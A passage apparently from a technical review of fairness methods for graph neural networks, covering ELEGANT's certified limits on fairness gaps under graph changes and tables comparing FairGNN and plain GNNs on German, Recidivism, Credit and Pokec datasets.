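- It applies to one set of test nodes as a whole, so it promises nothing to any individual.
- It says nothing about accuracy, or about leakage of s from the representations.
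- It guarantees a gap below η, which may itself be large.

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues set the limit η at 50% above the plain GCN's gap on the original graph. Their GCN had a 37-point gap on German, which would give a limit of 56 points. The largest certified change in that experiment was four edges together with an attribute change of size 10. German has about 22,000 edges, so four is about 0.02% of them, compared with the 1% to 5% that Zhang and colleagues altered on their graphs.

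The table shows ΔSP before and after wrapping, with accuracy in parentheses. JK is a GNN that combines the vectors from all its layers.

| GNN | German | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 50.6 → 16.3 (67.3 → 71.0) | 9.4 → 6.4 (89.8 → 89.9) | 13.0 → 8.9 (75.9 → 73.4) |
| GCN | 37.4 → 3.5 (59.6 → 58.2) | 10.1 → 9.6 (90.5 → 89.6) | 11.1 → 7.3 (65.8 → 65.2) |
| JK | 41.2 → 22.4 (63.3 → 62.3) | 10.1 → 6.3 (91.9 → 89.3) | 9.2 → 3.4 (76.6 → 77.7) |

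ELEGANT certified between 90% and 99% of the randomly drawn test sets. It also lowered ΔSP in all nine cases, although it is designed only to limit increases. Much of this reduction probably comes from step 5, which picks the fairest of many noisy predictions. That step needs s for every test node at prediction time, so it has the same legal and practical problems as methods such as FairProp. For ΔEO it also needs the true labels, which Dong and colleagues replace with labels predicted by a plain GCN.

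Dong and colleagues compared FairGNN with a GCN wrapped in ELEGANT on the German dataset while altering the graph, and the wrapped GCN had the smaller ΔEO at all four sizes of change. They did not wrap FairGNN itself. ELEGANT needs only a model's predictions, so it should also work around FairGNN, though each certificate would require many runs of the GNN.

### FairGNN's record inside other procedures

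| Procedure | Fair method inserted | FairGNN itself tested? | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed | Reweighting, FairRep or FairBatch, on tables | No | Small gaps on Adult with two of the three methods, little gain on census data |
| F2GNN | Penalty on ΔSP and ΔEO at each client | Only outside the federated setting | Global gaps below 2 points on Pokec, local gaps of 7 to 8 |
| Privacy attacks | Five fairness methods, alone and combined | Yes, its adversarial debiasing | Small gaps on Pokec, with about the same leakage of private attributes |
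| FairMILE | Fair merging and refinement around an embedding method | Only as a comparison | Smaller gaps on Credit, large loss of F1 on Pokec-n |
| Graph condensation | FairGNN, EDITS and others | Yes | No advantage over a plain GCN, which FairGNN also lacked on the full graph |
| Deliberately altered graph | Parity penalty, FairGNN, EDITS | Yes | FairGNN's gap rose but stayed below the plain GCN's |
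| ELEGANT | None, it wraps plain GNNs | Only as a comparison | A certified limit on the gap for small changes |
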